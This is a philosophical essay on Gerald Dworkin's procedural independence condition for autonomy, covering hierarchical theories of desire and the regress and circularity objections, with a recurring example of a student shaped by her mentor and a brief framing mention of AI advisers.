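# Dworkin's procedural independence condition and AI influence on what people endorse

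## What did Dworkin's condition require, and why did he add it?

Personal autonomy means governing one's own life. The word combines the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and it originally described city-states that ruled themselves. Foreign rule comes from outside a city, but a person's desires are all inside her, including those that other people put there. A theory of personal autonomy therefore needs another way to distinguish her own rule from someone else's.

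The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin) proposed one of the most influential ways of doing this. In papers from 1976 and 1981, he held that a person is autonomous when she identifies with the desires that move her, which he called authenticity, and when nothing has influenced that identification in a way that makes it alien to her, which he called procedural independence. He revised the account in a 1988 book. He wrote only a few lines about procedural independence and never defined it, but it applies to anyone or anything that can shape both what a person wants and how she feels about wanting it, such as a parent, a church, an advertiser, or an AI system that advises her every day.

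Kant used "autonomy" to mean the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. Personal autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains, can concern any part of a person's life, moral or not. It also differs from freedom of action. *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, Christman's 1988 survey of the field, gives the example of someone who acts on a preference implanted by hypnosis. She is free to do what she wants, but the problem is the preference itself.

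### Desires about desires

Dworkin built on the account of the mind in Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". People have first-order desires, which are desires to do or have things, and second-order desires, which are desires about those desires. For example, someone who craves a cigarette may be glad of the craving or wish it gone, and either attitude is a second-order desire.

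*Smoking & autonomy*, a paper on tobacco policy, applies this account to smokers. A smoker who wants a cigarette, and also wants to be moved by that want, is autonomous when she lights it. A smoker whose addiction compels her, against her own view of what should move her, is not autonomous. Frankfurt called such a person an unwilling addict. He added that someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving so that she can understand her patients, yet have no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt's concern is with the stronger attitude, wanting a particular desire to lead one to act, which he called a second-order volition.

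Frankfurt meant all this as a theory of free will, but writers on autonomy adopted it as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. On this model, the source of a first-order desire makes no difference to whether a person is autonomous. A craving may come from her chemistry, her upbringing or an advertisement, and she is autonomous with respect to it if she reflects on it and endorses it. This is attractive because nobody chooses her first desires, and a theory that required people to choose them would leave no one autonomous.

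Dworkin's authenticity condition adopts the two levels. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999), a thesis on his theory, collects his descriptions of identification. A person may assimilate the influences that motivate her and see herself as "the kind of person who wishes to be moved in particular ways". Or she may resent being moved in those ways, feel alienated from the influences, and prefer to be someone else. In these passages she is deciding whether a motive fits the person she means to be, so, as Vice points out, she is reflecting on her character as much as on any particular act.

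Christman points out that the word "identify" is ambiguous. It can mean acknowledging a desire as a fact about oneself, which proves very little, since I can acknowledge a desire that someone else drilled into me. It can also mean approving of the desire. This is more demanding, and perhaps too demanding, because it seems to follow that no one is autonomous with respect to any trait she regrets, and that a fully autonomous person would have to be perfect in her own eyes. Vice suggests a middle way, in which a rueful willingness to count the desire as part of oneself is enough. The approving sense is the important one for the question of outside influence, and the clearest name for it is "endorsement", meaning a person's reflective approval of being moved by one of her desires.

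Ana, a student, has a first-order desire to become a surgeon. She also endorses this desire, meaning she approves of having it. When she thinks about the long training and lost weekends, she is glad to be the sort of person who puts up with them, and she hopes she never loses the ambition. On the two-level picture, Ana is a model case because her desire and her attitude toward it agree.

Suppose Ana also had a mentor, a senior surgeon who took an interest in her when she was seventeen. Before they met, she had never thought of becoming a surgeon. The mentor awakened that ambition and also taught her to believe that it is noble, that people who have it are serious, and that losing it would be a kind of failure. Both her ambition and her opinion of it therefore came from the mentor rather than from Ana herself.

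### When the approval comes from somebody else

This may be harmless. Most people owe their best ambitions to someone, and often the same person convinced them that the ambition was worth having. The mentor could have influenced Ana by taking her into the operating theatre, introducing her to surgeons who loved the work and to two who had quit, and arguing with her when her reasons were poor. Or the mentor could have kept her from meeting the surgeons who had quit, turned cold whenever she spoke of anything other than surgery, and pressed her when she was exhausted, until any doubt felt to her like a character flaw.

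Ana ends both histories with the same desire and the same endorsement of it. If autonomy consists in agreement between the two levels, she is equally autonomous in both. Most people will want to say that something went wrong in the second history, but they can't do so using the two-level account. On that account, the only sign of a problem is a mismatch between what a person wants and what she approves of wanting, and a thorough influence leaves no mismatch.

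Christman makes the general point that a person cannot be autonomous in her lower-order desires when her endorsement of them results from manipulation at a higher level. If her approval is what makes a desire her own, approval that somebody else manufactured cannot do so. His example is a woman whose education and conditioning lead her to see the life of a subservient housewife as her true calling. She wants that life and approves of wanting it, so she passes the hierarchical test.

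The worry depends little on the desire being a bad one. Surgery is a fine career, and Ana may be good at it, enjoy it, and save many people. The complaint about the second history is that her approval of her ambition was supposed to be her own judgment, but the mentor had determined it in advance.

### From behaviour control to the "full formula"

Dworkin came to the problem through a practical debate about new techniques for changing how people act. His 1976 paper, "Autonomy and Behaviour Control", discussed operant conditioning (training by reward and punishment), psychotropic drugs, electrical stimulation of the brain, and psychosurgery. Defenders of these techniques claimed they were effective and morally legitimate, and some theorists held that a proper science of behaviour could do without the idea of autonomy altogether. Dworkin thought the practical and theoretical questions were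 connected, because there is little point in asking which techniques damage autonomy unless it is possible and worth having. If it is, different techniques may affect it "in distinctive ways, and to different degrees", and those differences may matter a lot in deciding which ones people should use.

Techniques like these expose the weakness of a bare two-level theory. A prison programme might use drugs and rewards to make a violent man calm. If he hates his new calm, he fails the authenticity condition. But if a better-designed programme also makes him pleased to be calm, he meets the condition even though his autonomy has still been damaged. The theory would therefore be more lenient towards more powerful techniques, which would make it useless in a debate about behaviour control.

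Dworkin rejected the requirement that a person's desires start with her. Vice quotes the 1976 paper's view that autonomy "cannot be located on the level of first-order considerations". A person cannot adopt her motives from nothing, but she "can still judge them after the fact", in Dworkin's phrase, by stepping back and forming an attitude to the factors that influence her. So it matters little that the mentor gave Ana the idea of surgery, as long as she could then step back and judge it. Autonomy depends heavily on that judgment, so the judgment itself needs protection. According to Scott's *Informed Consent and Respect for Autonomy* (2007), the 1976 account already required both that a person's first-order and second-order desires agree and that she had acquired the second-order ones in a procedurally independent way.

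Dworkin gave the best-known statement of the condition five years later, in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981). He linked autonomy to identification and critical reflection, and added that the process of identification must itself satisfy "certain procedural constraints". According to what he called the full formula, a person is autonomous if he identifies with his desires, goals and values, and if nothing has influenced the identification in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual". In Dworkin's terms, motives can be a person's, in the sense that she has them and they drive what she does, without being her *own*.

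Dworkin knew that "in some way alien" left his condition incomplete. In his next sentence, which Christman also quotes, he says that spelling out procedural independence means distinguishing the influences on people's "reflective and critical faculties" that "subvert them" from those that "promote and improve them". This contrast is more helpful than "alien" because it allows for influences that improve a person's independence. For example, a teacher who shows Ana how to notice when she is flattering herself influences what she endorses, probably for life, and makes her endorsements more her own.

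The two sentences differ slightly. The formula concerns whether something has made a particular act of identification alien, while the explanation that follows concerns whether something has subverted a person's general faculties for reflection. An influence could do one without the other. For example, the mentor might get Ana to approve of one thing without examining it, yet leave her judgement otherwise unimpaired. Dworkin did not have to choose between the two ideas in 1981, but his 1988 revision relies heavily on the second.

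The condition also separates Dworkin from Frankfurt more sharply than their shared vocabulary suggests. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes "structural" from "procedural" versions of the two-level approach, and puts Frankfurt with the former and Dworkin with the latter. For a structural theorist, whether a person is autonomous depends only on how her attitudes are arranged at the time. For Dworkin in 1981, it also depends on how she came to approve of them, which can differ between two people with identical attitudes. His theory is to that extent historical, though it is unusual in that how a person came to endorse a desire matters much more than how she came to have it.

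### Which influences did Dworkin name?

In his 1988 book, in a passage that Scott quotes at length, Dworkin named the influences to be distinguished as "hypnotic suggestion, manipulation, coercive persuasion, subliminal influence, and so forth". Later writers usually explain procedural independence as freedom from manipulation, deception and coercion. Both lists include manipulation, but Dworkin's omits deception and mentions coercion only in the phrase "coercive persuasion", which is different from a threat.

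The familiar wording of the condition comes from Dworkin's interpreters and varies among them. Vice gives "manipulation, deception, brain-washing" as examples of psychological interference, and adds physical force and mental capacities below some threshold. Scott speaks of "coercion or manipulation", and later includes lying in a list of his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions only manipulation when it describes the independence that self-rule involves. Dworkin's "and so forth" leaves room for additions, but these additions change the condition in different ways.

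Ordinary coercion hardly needs the second condition, procedural independence, because the authenticity condition already accounts for what is wrong. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint may well approve of his desire to stay alive, but he resents having to act on it at the robber's bidding, so he is alienated from his motive. In coercive persuasion, however, the person under pressure ends up agreeing, and by the time the pressure stops she holds the new view and thinks well of herself for holding it. She then meets the authenticity condition, and only a condition on how she came to approve can account for what is wrong.

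It is harder to say whether deception violates procedural independence. Suppose the mentor tells Ana that surgeons rarely regret their choice, knowing this to be false. Ana weighs the claim sensibly and concludes that her ambition is a good one to have. Her faculties have worked properly, but on false information. If procedural independence protects the faculties themselves, it is not obvious that the mentor has violated it. If it protects the particular endorsement, the lie seems to make that endorsement alien, since the mentor chose Ana's conclusion and then supplied a premise that would lead her there. Writers who count deception as a violation are in effect choosing the second reading, which is probably the more natural one, though Dworkin's text does not require it.

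Dworkin insisted that the distinction between influences be made in "a non ad hoc fashion". A list of influences is ad hoc if its items share nothing except that each strikes us as objectionable. Such a list might include hypnosis because it seems sinister and leave out a good education because it seems wholesome. Even if every entry is correct, the list doesn't help us judge an influence that nobody has yet considered. A principle would explain why hypnotic suggestion belongs on the list, and we could apply the same explanation to new cases.

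Dworkin listed four threats to procedural independence but gave no principle behind them. Scott reports that the philosopher Law complained of this, calling the list excellent but saying that it does not suggest how to define procedural independence. Scott proposes defining it negatively, as we define innocence by the absence of guilt because it is hard to define otherwise. A court of philosophers could presume that a person's endorsements are independent until someone shows that an influence on the list produced them. He admits that this may be ad hoc and that Dworkin would not have favoured it, but thinks that applied philosophy must sometimes make do. This is reasonable advice for a doctor with a consent form, but it does not tell her which influences to list.

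Vice also reads the condition negatively, for a different reason. She takes it to rule out certain histories, and denies that it requires every desire to have a particular kind of history. This fits Dworkin's general approach. He described his theory as a characterisation of autonomy and declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions, because these would remove the complexity that makes the concept useful. There is some tension between this refusal and the demand for a distinction that is not ad hoc. A philosopher who doubts that autonomy has a strict definition can still ask for a principled line between good and bad influence, but should expect it to be blurred in places.

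### The change of 1988

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), which opens with the chapter *The nature of autonomy*, Dworkin dropped the requirement that a person actually identify with her desires. He now wrote that the crucial thing is "the capacity to raise the question" of whether one identifies with or rejects one's reasons for acting. He redefined autonomy as a second-order capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. He also wanted the person to have some ability to act on her preferences. Ana can therefore be autonomous even if she has never asked herself whether she approves of her ambition, provided that she could ask and that her answer would have some effect.

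One of Dworkin's main reasons, which Scott quotes, is that autonomy seems to be a "global rather than a local concept". It describes a whole way of living and can only be judged over an extended period of a person's life. Identification, however, comes and goes. Ana may embrace her ambition on Monday, loathe it after a night shift on Thursday, and embrace it again after some sleep, but it would be odd to say that she lost her autonomy while she loathed it.

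Another reason, which bears directly on procedural independence, concerns what is wrong with brainwashing and manipulation. Dworkin argued that we object mainly to the interference with the victim's "capacity or ability either to make or reject" identifications, as Vice quotes him, and less to the particular identifications the victim ends up with. A cult that happens to leave a recruit with sensible opinions about diet has still damaged his ability to change those opinions.

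The older formula also made autonomy too easy to acquire. Scott gives the example of a young woman who wants to take the contraceptive pill because it works but, after a Catholic upbringing, wishes she did not want to. Her desires at the two levels conflict, so her decision fails the authenticity condition and is not autonomous. Tired of being torn, she drops the second-order wish. Her decision now counts as autonomous, although she has not learned or settled anything. If she changed her mind every month and changed her second-order desire to match, every decision would count as autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a further motive, the objection that people have authentic traits they do not approve of. This objection does not apply if autonomy requires only the capacity to ask whether one approves of a trait, since a person can ask and answer no.

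Vice objects that on the new account, someone could count as autonomous without ever examining her motives or directing her life, because she could have the capacity to do so and never use it. Imagine that Ana has an excellent critical mind but gets no benefit from it in her own career, because the mentor keeps her too busy to examine it. Vice accepts Dworkin's worry about fluctuating approval but thinks he draws the wrong conclusion from it. An autonomous person does not have to re-examine every motive every time. She can have thought about a kind of desire once, reached a view, and relied on it since, which makes her identifications fairly stable without making them rigid. If that is right, a global account can include actual endorsement.

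Scott says that Dworkin kept procedural independence, and the 1988 passage on hypnotic suggestion and other such influences supports this. But the short definition of autonomy as a capacity does not mention the condition. Vice notes the omission and cites Alfred Mele, another philosopher of autonomy, who remarks that this definition makes autonomy look like a "wholly internal matter", since a person has the capacity or lacks it regardless of how she acquired it. The most plausible reading is that the condition remains but serves a different purpose. In the full formula it tests whether an endorsement originated in the right way, while in the revised account it protects the capacities a person uses to make and withdraw endorsements.

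The full formula and the revised account can give different results for Ana. Suppose her mentor once used hypnosis to implant her approval of surgery, and did nothing else. She fails the full formula because hypnosis produced her endorsement. Under the revised account, her autonomy depends on what she can do now. If she can still ask whether she really wants to be a surgeon, take the question seriously and act on a negative answer, her autonomy seems to have survived the hypnosis. If the suggestion also stops her from asking, or makes her always reach the same answer, her autonomy has not survived. Now suppose instead that she formed her opinion of surgery at home from her mother's example, but the mentor spent five years teaching her to bring every doubt to him and to drop it when he frowned. He didn't produce her endorsement, but he has badly damaged her capacity to question it.

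Vice prefers the more forgiving treatment of history. She argues that compulsion rules out autonomy completely only when it destroys a person's ability ever to assess or change her values. People do outgrow what others forced on them, and a theory that ruled this out would imply that they are helpless against their past. Her view seems right about a whole life, but it is less satisfying about the years before a person reassesses her values, when she acts every day on an approval that someone else instilled in her.

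The revised account has not displaced the earlier one. Vice describes the full formula as the most influential version and the one most often treated as Dworkin's core view. It persists for good reason, since many practical questions are about a particular desire or choice rather than the whole person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who are autonomous in general, though some cannot control their smoking. Similarly, learning that Ana is a reflective person on the whole only partly answers whether her approval of a surgical career is her own.

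### Independence from what?

Dworkin did not use "independence" to mean that a person's endorsements must owe nothing to anyone else, and he could not have. As Vice puts it, that would require the source of my desires to be me, and not my family, my church or the community around me, and no human being has ever met that requirement. She takes from Joel Feinberg the observation that the self that chooses is itself the product of outside influences and of an earlier, less fully formed self. These earlier selves lead back to a child who has not endorsed anything.

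Feinberg also argues that to reflect rationally is to test less certain principles against more settled ones, so a person with no settled convictions could not reflect at all. Stanley Benn, whom Vice also quotes, makes the same point when he denies that autonomy is "a capacity for conjuring criteria out of nowhere". Removing all influence would therefore not make a person's judgment purer. To decide whether her ambition deserves her approval, Ana needs some idea of what makes work worthwhile, and she will have got that idea from somebody, quite possibly the mentor. Dworkin therefore had to distinguish better influences from worse ones, rather than simply count them.

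Dworkin also refused to require independence in what a person chooses, which he called substantive independence, as opposed to procedural independence. Theories that require substantive independence hold that a person who takes orders, or who lets a tradition or another person decide for her, is for that reason not autonomous, however she came to live that way. Dworkin's own conception was formal, meaning that it places no limits on what an autonomous person may decide. In the 1988 book he wrote that "the autonomous person can be a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner".

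Ana can therefore decide, after thinking hard about it, that the mentor knows the profession and she does not, and that she will apply wherever he tells her to. Her choices from then on would depend on him completely, but she would still satisfy the condition if the decision to defer to him was her own. Scott reaches a parallel conclusion about medicine, where a patient can autonomously ask her doctors to decide for her. Neither Ana nor the patient would have procedural independence if she came to approve of the arrangement because someone had subverted her ability to judge it.

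Vice sets out several reasons Dworkin gave for stopping there. If autonomy ruled out in principle living as God, a priest or a community directs, it would be incompatible with loyalty, commitment and love, and it would be hard to see why anyone should want to be autonomous. Dworkin also appealed to a Kantian respect for persons. People shape their lives and give them meaning in many different ways, and a concept that favoured some of those ways would fail to respect people who had chosen others. Finally, a basic moral concept has to be one that people can share, and they are unlikely to share one that includes a particular picture of the good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point, that substantive conditions in general threaten to reserve autonomy for ways of life that a particular political or theoretical outlook finds acceptable. Some philosophers, including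 Natalie Stoljar, Paul Benson and Marina Oshana, still want a substantive condition.

Dworkin allowed one connection between autonomy and the content of a life. He thought that people who regularly reflect on their own values will tend to grow suspicious of ways of thinking that depend on "the uncritical acceptance of authority, tradition, and custom". He offered this as a plausible expectation about human psychology, not as part of the definition of autonomy. On this view, if Ana reflected for years and still did everything the mentor told her, she would be unusual but still autonomous.

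## Does the condition run in a circle or start an endless regress?

Dworkin's second condition depends on the words "alien" and "subvert", which he did not define. Critics can therefore raise three objections. The regress objection is that nobody can certify an endorsement as a person's own without an endless series of further endorsements. The circularity objection is that nobody can recognise a subverting influence without already knowing what autonomy is. The more modest vagueness objection is that the two words do not settle the cases people argue about. Writers often treat these objections as one, but a good answer to one may not address another.

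### The regress

The philosopher Irving Thalberg began *Hierarchical Analyses of Unfree Action* (1978) by asking what is wrong with desires that come from childhood conditioning, brainwashing, brain surgery, hypnosis or addiction. He wanted to know what it is about these desires, "or their origin", that separates them from harmless ones. A two-level theorist can answer that the person does not endorse them, and Dworkin can add that her endorsement must be procedurally independent. As Christman reports, Thalberg thought this addition merely introduced an infinite regress. The argument goes as follows:

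1. A desire is a person's own only if she endorses it.
2. Her endorsement can make the desire her own only if the endorsement is itself her own.
3. Any attitude, including an endorsement, becomes her own only when she endorses it from a higher level.
4. So her endorsement needs another endorsement above it, which needs another, without end.
5. Nobody has an endless series of endorsements.
6. So nobody has any desire that is her own.

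Ana wants to be a surgeon and approves of wanting it. Her mentor taught her to approve, so a critic asks whether the approval is her own. Suppose she reflects and finds that she is glad to admire ambition. Her mentor may have taught her that too. Holton's metaphysics lecture notes, *Frankfurt II*, make the same point with a hypnotist who implants a second-order desire. Adding a third-order desire doesn't solve the problem, because hypnosis or a microchip could have implanted that one too.

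Adding more endorsements, even infinitely many, would not supply what is missing, so the trouble does not lie in premise 5 and the limits of human minds. Suppose Ana had an unlimited mind and an approval at every level. A sufficiently thorough hypnotist could have implanted the whole series, with each approval endorsed by the one above it, and she would govern herself no better than before.

Premise 3 is the weak point, because Dworkin had no need to accept it. Procedural independence is a condition on the causes of an endorsement, so Ana can meet it without having any attitude to her endorsement. The regress may seem to apply to his theory partly because of the word "alien". Vice uses "alienation" to mean a lack of identification. If Ana's endorsement is alien to her whenever she fails to identify with it, then procedural independence requires her to identify with her own act of identifying,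 and the regress starts. But if it is alien because an influence subverted her judgment, the theory needs no third level. Dworkin's contrast between subverting and improving people's faculties favours this second reading.

Dworkin replied to such criticisms in his 1988 book, saying, as Vice reports, that his subject was autonomous people, not autonomous acts. Treating autonomy as a capacity helps a little. Ana's capacity for reflection doesn't need her approval to be hers, any more than her eyesight does. But Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), judged that the reply leaves Dworkin's theory incomplete, and he seems to be right. Someone can tamper with a capacity as well as a desire, so Dworkin still needs a way to distinguish tampering with a capacity from training it.

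### Where can the series stop?

A theorist who stops at the second level, with Ana's approval of her ambition, faces a difficulty whether or not that approval is Ana's own.

If Ana's approval is not her own, then an attitude that isn't hers is supposed to make her ambition hers. Christman called this the "ab initio problem", from the Latin for "from the beginning", because desires would count as autonomous without having autonomous foundations. In property law, a buyer normally gets no better title than the seller had, so someone who buys a bicycle from a thief does not become its owner. If hypnosis produced Ana's approval, it is similarly hard to see how that approval could make anything else her own.

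If something other than a further endorsement makes the approval her own, the theorist has to say what it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls this the incompleteness problem, since the two-level model would then leave out part of what makes people autonomous. This difficulty is much milder, and *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* (2000), a defence of hierarchical theories, even suggests that "supplementary" would be a more accurate name for it once an enlarged model had supplied the missing part.

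Other theories of autonomy face the same choice. Taylor's *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive* distinguishes active accounts, on which an agent must in some way sanction her action, from passive accounts, which drop that requirement. Active accounts are vulnerable to the regress. Passive accounts are meant to avoid it, but they face a version of the incompleteness problem instead.

The comparison with property also shows how a critic can overstate the ab initio problem. A chain of title starts with somebody who acquired the thing without buying it, such as the fisherman who caught the fish. He didn't get his title from an earlier owner, but he didn't steal the fish. *Autonomy beyond Voluntarism* credits the philosopher David Zimmerman with the parallel point that anyone who thinks autonomous people are part of the natural world must accept that autonomy develops out of something that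 was not autonomous.

Ana got her earliest idea that work should help others from her mother, before Ana could endorse anything. She did not acquire it autonomously, but her mother did not have to subvert anyone's judgment to give it to her. A hypnotist who implanted Ana's approval of surgery would have subverted her judgment. Neither foundation is autonomous, but only the hypnotist's is disturbing. So the principle worth defending is that an endorsement cannot make a desire a person's own if an illegitimate influence produced the endorsement. This principle is narrower than the one that generates the problem, and it is close to procedural independence itself.

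Robert Noggle goes further in accepting non-autonomous beginnings. According to Steven Weimer's *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation* (2014), Noggle holds that manipulation is compatible with autonomy when it helps to form a person's first "coherent and stable self", but not when it adds new elements to an existing self. If the mentor had been Ana's guardian and had used the same pressure and isolation on her when she was four, she would have had no earlier self for the ambition to be alien to. Weimer sides with Mikhail Valdman, who finds it implausible that anything important, such as whether Ana is accountable for her actions, could depend on which set of desires and commitments she happened to acquire first. Valdman's objection is a strong reason not to excuse the manipulation of children. It does not affect Zimmerman's weaker point that a person's reflection has to begin from something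 she has not endorsed.

### Frankfurt's appeal to decisiveness

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He conceded that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, but he held that a person can end it by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that ending the series there is arbitrary unless she has a reason to do so.

Frankfurt gave his fuller answer in the 1987 paper "Identification and Wholeheartedness". An endorsement is decisive, he wrote, when the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind. He compared her to someone checking a sum, who could go on checking for ever but does not stop arbitrarily if she has worked carefully and is confident that another check would give the same total. She might be wrong, but so might anyone who finishes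 deliberating. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt also held that by deciding, a person tries to overcome a division within herself and commits herself to an intention that will constrain her later preferences.

This is a good answer to Watson. If Ana has thought hard about surgery and can find no real doubt, it would be strange to demand that she also examine her approval of her approval. Lawrence Haworth, whose book on autonomy Christman surveys, similarly holds that people must look far enough for reasons but need not go to "heroic lengths of deliberating endlessly".

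In Christman's counterexample to this answer, a hypnotist makes someone identify with a desire and instructs her to go on identifying with it even after she learns about the hypnosis. Her endorsement fully meets Frankfurt's standard for decisiveness, since no inquiry will change her mind and she believes that none would. If she is not autonomous, decisive identification is not sufficient for autonomy. If she is autonomous, the ab initio problem returns, because her autonomy depends on something the hypnotist did.

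The comparison with arithmetic supports this. Confidence in a sum gives some reason to accept it because careful checking normally responds to the figures. If a hypnotist has made someone certain that the total is 412 whatever the figures are, her certainty is no reason to accept the total. Ana's certainty about surgery would likewise be no reason to accept her conclusion if the mentor had arranged for her to feel certain whatever she found out. Decisiveness explains why she may reasonably stop reflecting, but it can't show that her reflection was working properly.

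Frankfurt could call the hypnotised person autonomous. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the cause of a person's higher-order desires does not matter as long as she identifies with them. This position is consistent, but Dworkin cannot adopt it, because he added procedural independence to rule out calling such people autonomous. *Disputing Autonomy* treats Frankfurt's structural theory and Dworkin's procedural theory as different responses to the regress.

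Christman also considers a more demanding sense of "decisive" that requires objectively good reasons for the person to identify with her desire, whatever she knows or wants. He rejects this because it separates autonomy from the decisions and judgments of actual people. If surgery really is the best career for Ana, her approval would pass the test even if a hypnotist had implanted it, so a manipulator could respect her autonomy simply by choosing well for her. In his survey, Christman recalls Isaiah Berlin's related warning that people who believe they know what reason requires of others may feel entitled to bully them in the name of their "real" selves.

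### Friedman's reluctant dishwasher

The regress argument assumes that an attitude's authority must come from a higher-order attitude. In her 1986 paper "Autonomy and the Split-Level Self", Marilyn Friedman asked why higher-order attitudes should have this authority. Christman describes Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing has conditioned her to accept an oppressive standard of how a wife should behave, which supplies her higher-order principles. She hates washing the dishes but makes herself do it out of regard for her role. A theorist who looks for her true self in her higher-order attitudes will find it in the conditioned principles and treat her hatred of the chore as an unruly impulse, but most people will think the hatred expresses her better.

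Others have made similar complaints. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, points out that these theories use "higher" in two senses. A second-order desire is higher because it is about another desire, but it does not follow that it has more authority, as theorists assume. Holton borrows an example from Jeanette Kennett, in which someone wants to want strawberries because liking them would be socially useful. This desire is second-order, but nobody would think it reveals the person's deepest self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people's reflective judgments about themselves are often rationalisations or self-deception. Vice notices that Dworkin describes how higher-order preferences can change or eliminate lower-order desires but never mentions influence in the other direction.

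Suppose Ana sincerely believes that her ambition is noble, but feels relieved each time a hospital placement falls through. The relief may be the only part of her attitude to surgery that the mentor did not influence. Yet it counts as a lapse on the two-level picture, and the mentor has taught her to see it that way.

Reversing the ranking would be a mistake. Ana's relief could come from ordinary fear of a hard job, which she would be right to overcome, and an addict's craving is no more his own than his wish to be rid of it. Friedman's case supports only the conclusion that an attitude's level does not settle whether it is the person's own. Friedman proposed that a person becomes autonomous by integrating her motives, intermediate standards and highest principles, with no level taking priority. On this view the dishwasher's hatred counts for something, because her motives and principles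 are plainly not integrated.

Christman objects that a manipulator can produce integration too. Enough conditioning could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, all of them produced by her conditioners. Requiring coherence over a lifetime does not help, because severe enough conditioning could make her go on developing her life according to their directives. The more skilled the mentor is, the sooner Ana's relief will disappear, and on the integration view she would become more autonomous as her relief faded.

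Friedman's case does less damage to Dworkin than to Frankfurt. Dworkin can reply that conditioning subverted the woman's acceptance of her principles, so she fails the full formula even though she approves of doing the dishes. But he also described autonomy as stepping back from one's motives and judging them, which treats her hatred only as something to be judged. He could keep his two conditions and fix this by treating persistent first-order resistance as evidence that some influence has distorted her higher-order judgment. That evidence would not be conclusive, and a lack of resistance would prove little, because conditioning can remove resistance too.

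### The circle

Procedural independence avoids the regress because it concerns the causes of an endorsement. But a theorist who relies on causes must distinguish the bad ones from the good ones, and this exposes the condition to the circularity objection:

1. An endorsement makes a desire the person's own only if no illegitimate influence produced the endorsement.
2. An influence is illegitimate if it subverts her autonomous reflection.
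3. Her reflection is autonomous if it is free of illegitimate influence.
4. So nobody can tell which influences are illegitimate without already knowing which influences are illegitimate.

The mentor turned cold whenever Ana spoke of anything other than surgery. This coldness was illegitimate if it subverted her autonomous reflection, and her reflection was autonomous if nothing illegitimate affected it. To decide whether the coldness was illegitimate, we therefore already need to know whether it was. One observer thinks teachers normally show disappointment this way, and another thinks it was emotional blackmail. Both can apply the test and keep the opinion they started with.

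A remark in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the problem goes deeper than Dworkin's wording. One could claim that independence has no fixed meaning, and no necessary connection with self-government, until we know which kinds of independence self-government requires. If so, a theorist would have to understand self-government before using independence to explain it.

The usual way to avoid the circle is to describe the bad influences without mentioning autonomy. Courts do something similar with juries. A verdict is fair only if no improper influence reached the jury, and an influence is improper if it makes the verdict unfair. These definitions are circular, but a judge can describe a bribe without using the word "unfair" by saying that somebody paid a juror to vote a certain way. The judge can also explain that bribes, threats and private chats with a witness all move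 jurors by something other than the evidence heard in court.

Dworkin's wording leaves room for this. Premise 2 of the circle refers to autonomous reflection, but he wrote of influences that subvert people's "reflective and critical faculties", and a psychologist might be able to describe damage to those faculties without taking a view on autonomy. A psychologist could identify some of the influences he lists, such as hypnotic suggestion and subliminal influence, in a laboratory. "Manipulation" and "coercive persuasion" are harder to identify this way, because people mostly use these words for influence they already object to. Whether the mentor manipulated Ana depends on whether he went too far, which was the original question. The circle therefore returns for manipulation and coercive persuasion, the listed influences that matter most in ordinary life.

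Even a list without loaded words would lack the principle that the judge has. Sarah Buss makes this complaint about theories that base autonomy on deliberation. As Weimer summarises it, these theories have no principled way to sort influences and typically just list examples such as brainwashing and hypnosis. Buss's own theory relies on pathology. Roughly, a trait is disabling, in the sense that matters for autonomy, if it typically prevents members of the agent's species from meeting a basic need without exceptional effort. This test is not circular, because a doctor could apply it without thinking about autonomy.

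An independent description of the influences escapes the circle, but it may still pick out the wrong ones. Weimer imagines a mad scientist who removes a person's handicap against her will, after she has thought about it reasonably rationally and decided to keep it. Buss's account implies that he has promoted her autonomy, but Weimer thinks he has undermined it.

Weimer looks for the principle in the person's capacities. In his view, the capacities that make someone a rationally reflective being are part of her identity and can confer autonomy on what they produce, whereas hypnosis and brainwashing are not part of it. This gives a reason to treat a teacher who shows Ana how to notice flattery differently from a hypnotist who implants her approval of surgery, because the teacher adds to the capacities she judges with while the hypnotist bypasses them. Weimer acknowledges a problem with this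 solution. It ends the regress with what he calls an "unmoved mover", a source of autonomy whose own history cannot matter, which raises the question of what to think when a manipulator has supplied that source.

A principle based on capacities also brings in standards of good reasoning. Christman worries that if autonomy requires skill in reasoning, cleverer people will have more of it, and paternalism towards the less clever will look easier to justify. Dworkin's condition can avoid some of this problem because it concerns what an influence did to a person's faculties, not how good they were beforehand. Ana can complain that the mentor made her reasoning worse even if she was not a brilliant reasoner to begin with.

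Christman has a more general argument against independent lists. He says that for any process that is supposed to subvert autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices to be formed that way. For example, a smoker might pay a hypnotist to make her hate cigarettes, and she might be glad of the resulting desire. Hypnosis is on Dworkin's list, but she seems to be governing herself well. The natural repair is to count hypnosis as illegitimate unless the person autonomously agreed to it, but this puts the word "autonomously" back into the definition.

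This need not be a vicious circle. The definition can have two parts:

- An endorsement is independent if no influence on the list produced it.
- An endorsement that a listed influence did produce is also independent if the person had agreed to that influence beforehand, and an independent endorsement lay behind her agreement.

The second part uses the word "independent", but always applies it to something earlier. "Ancestor" can be defined in the same way, since your ancestors are your parents and your parents' ancestors. Because every life has a beginning, tracing the history back must eventually lead to an endorsement that involved either no listed influence or a listed influence without proper agreement. The smoker passes if she chose her hypnotist with a clear head, while Ana fails if the mentor wore down her judgment before obtaining her consent.

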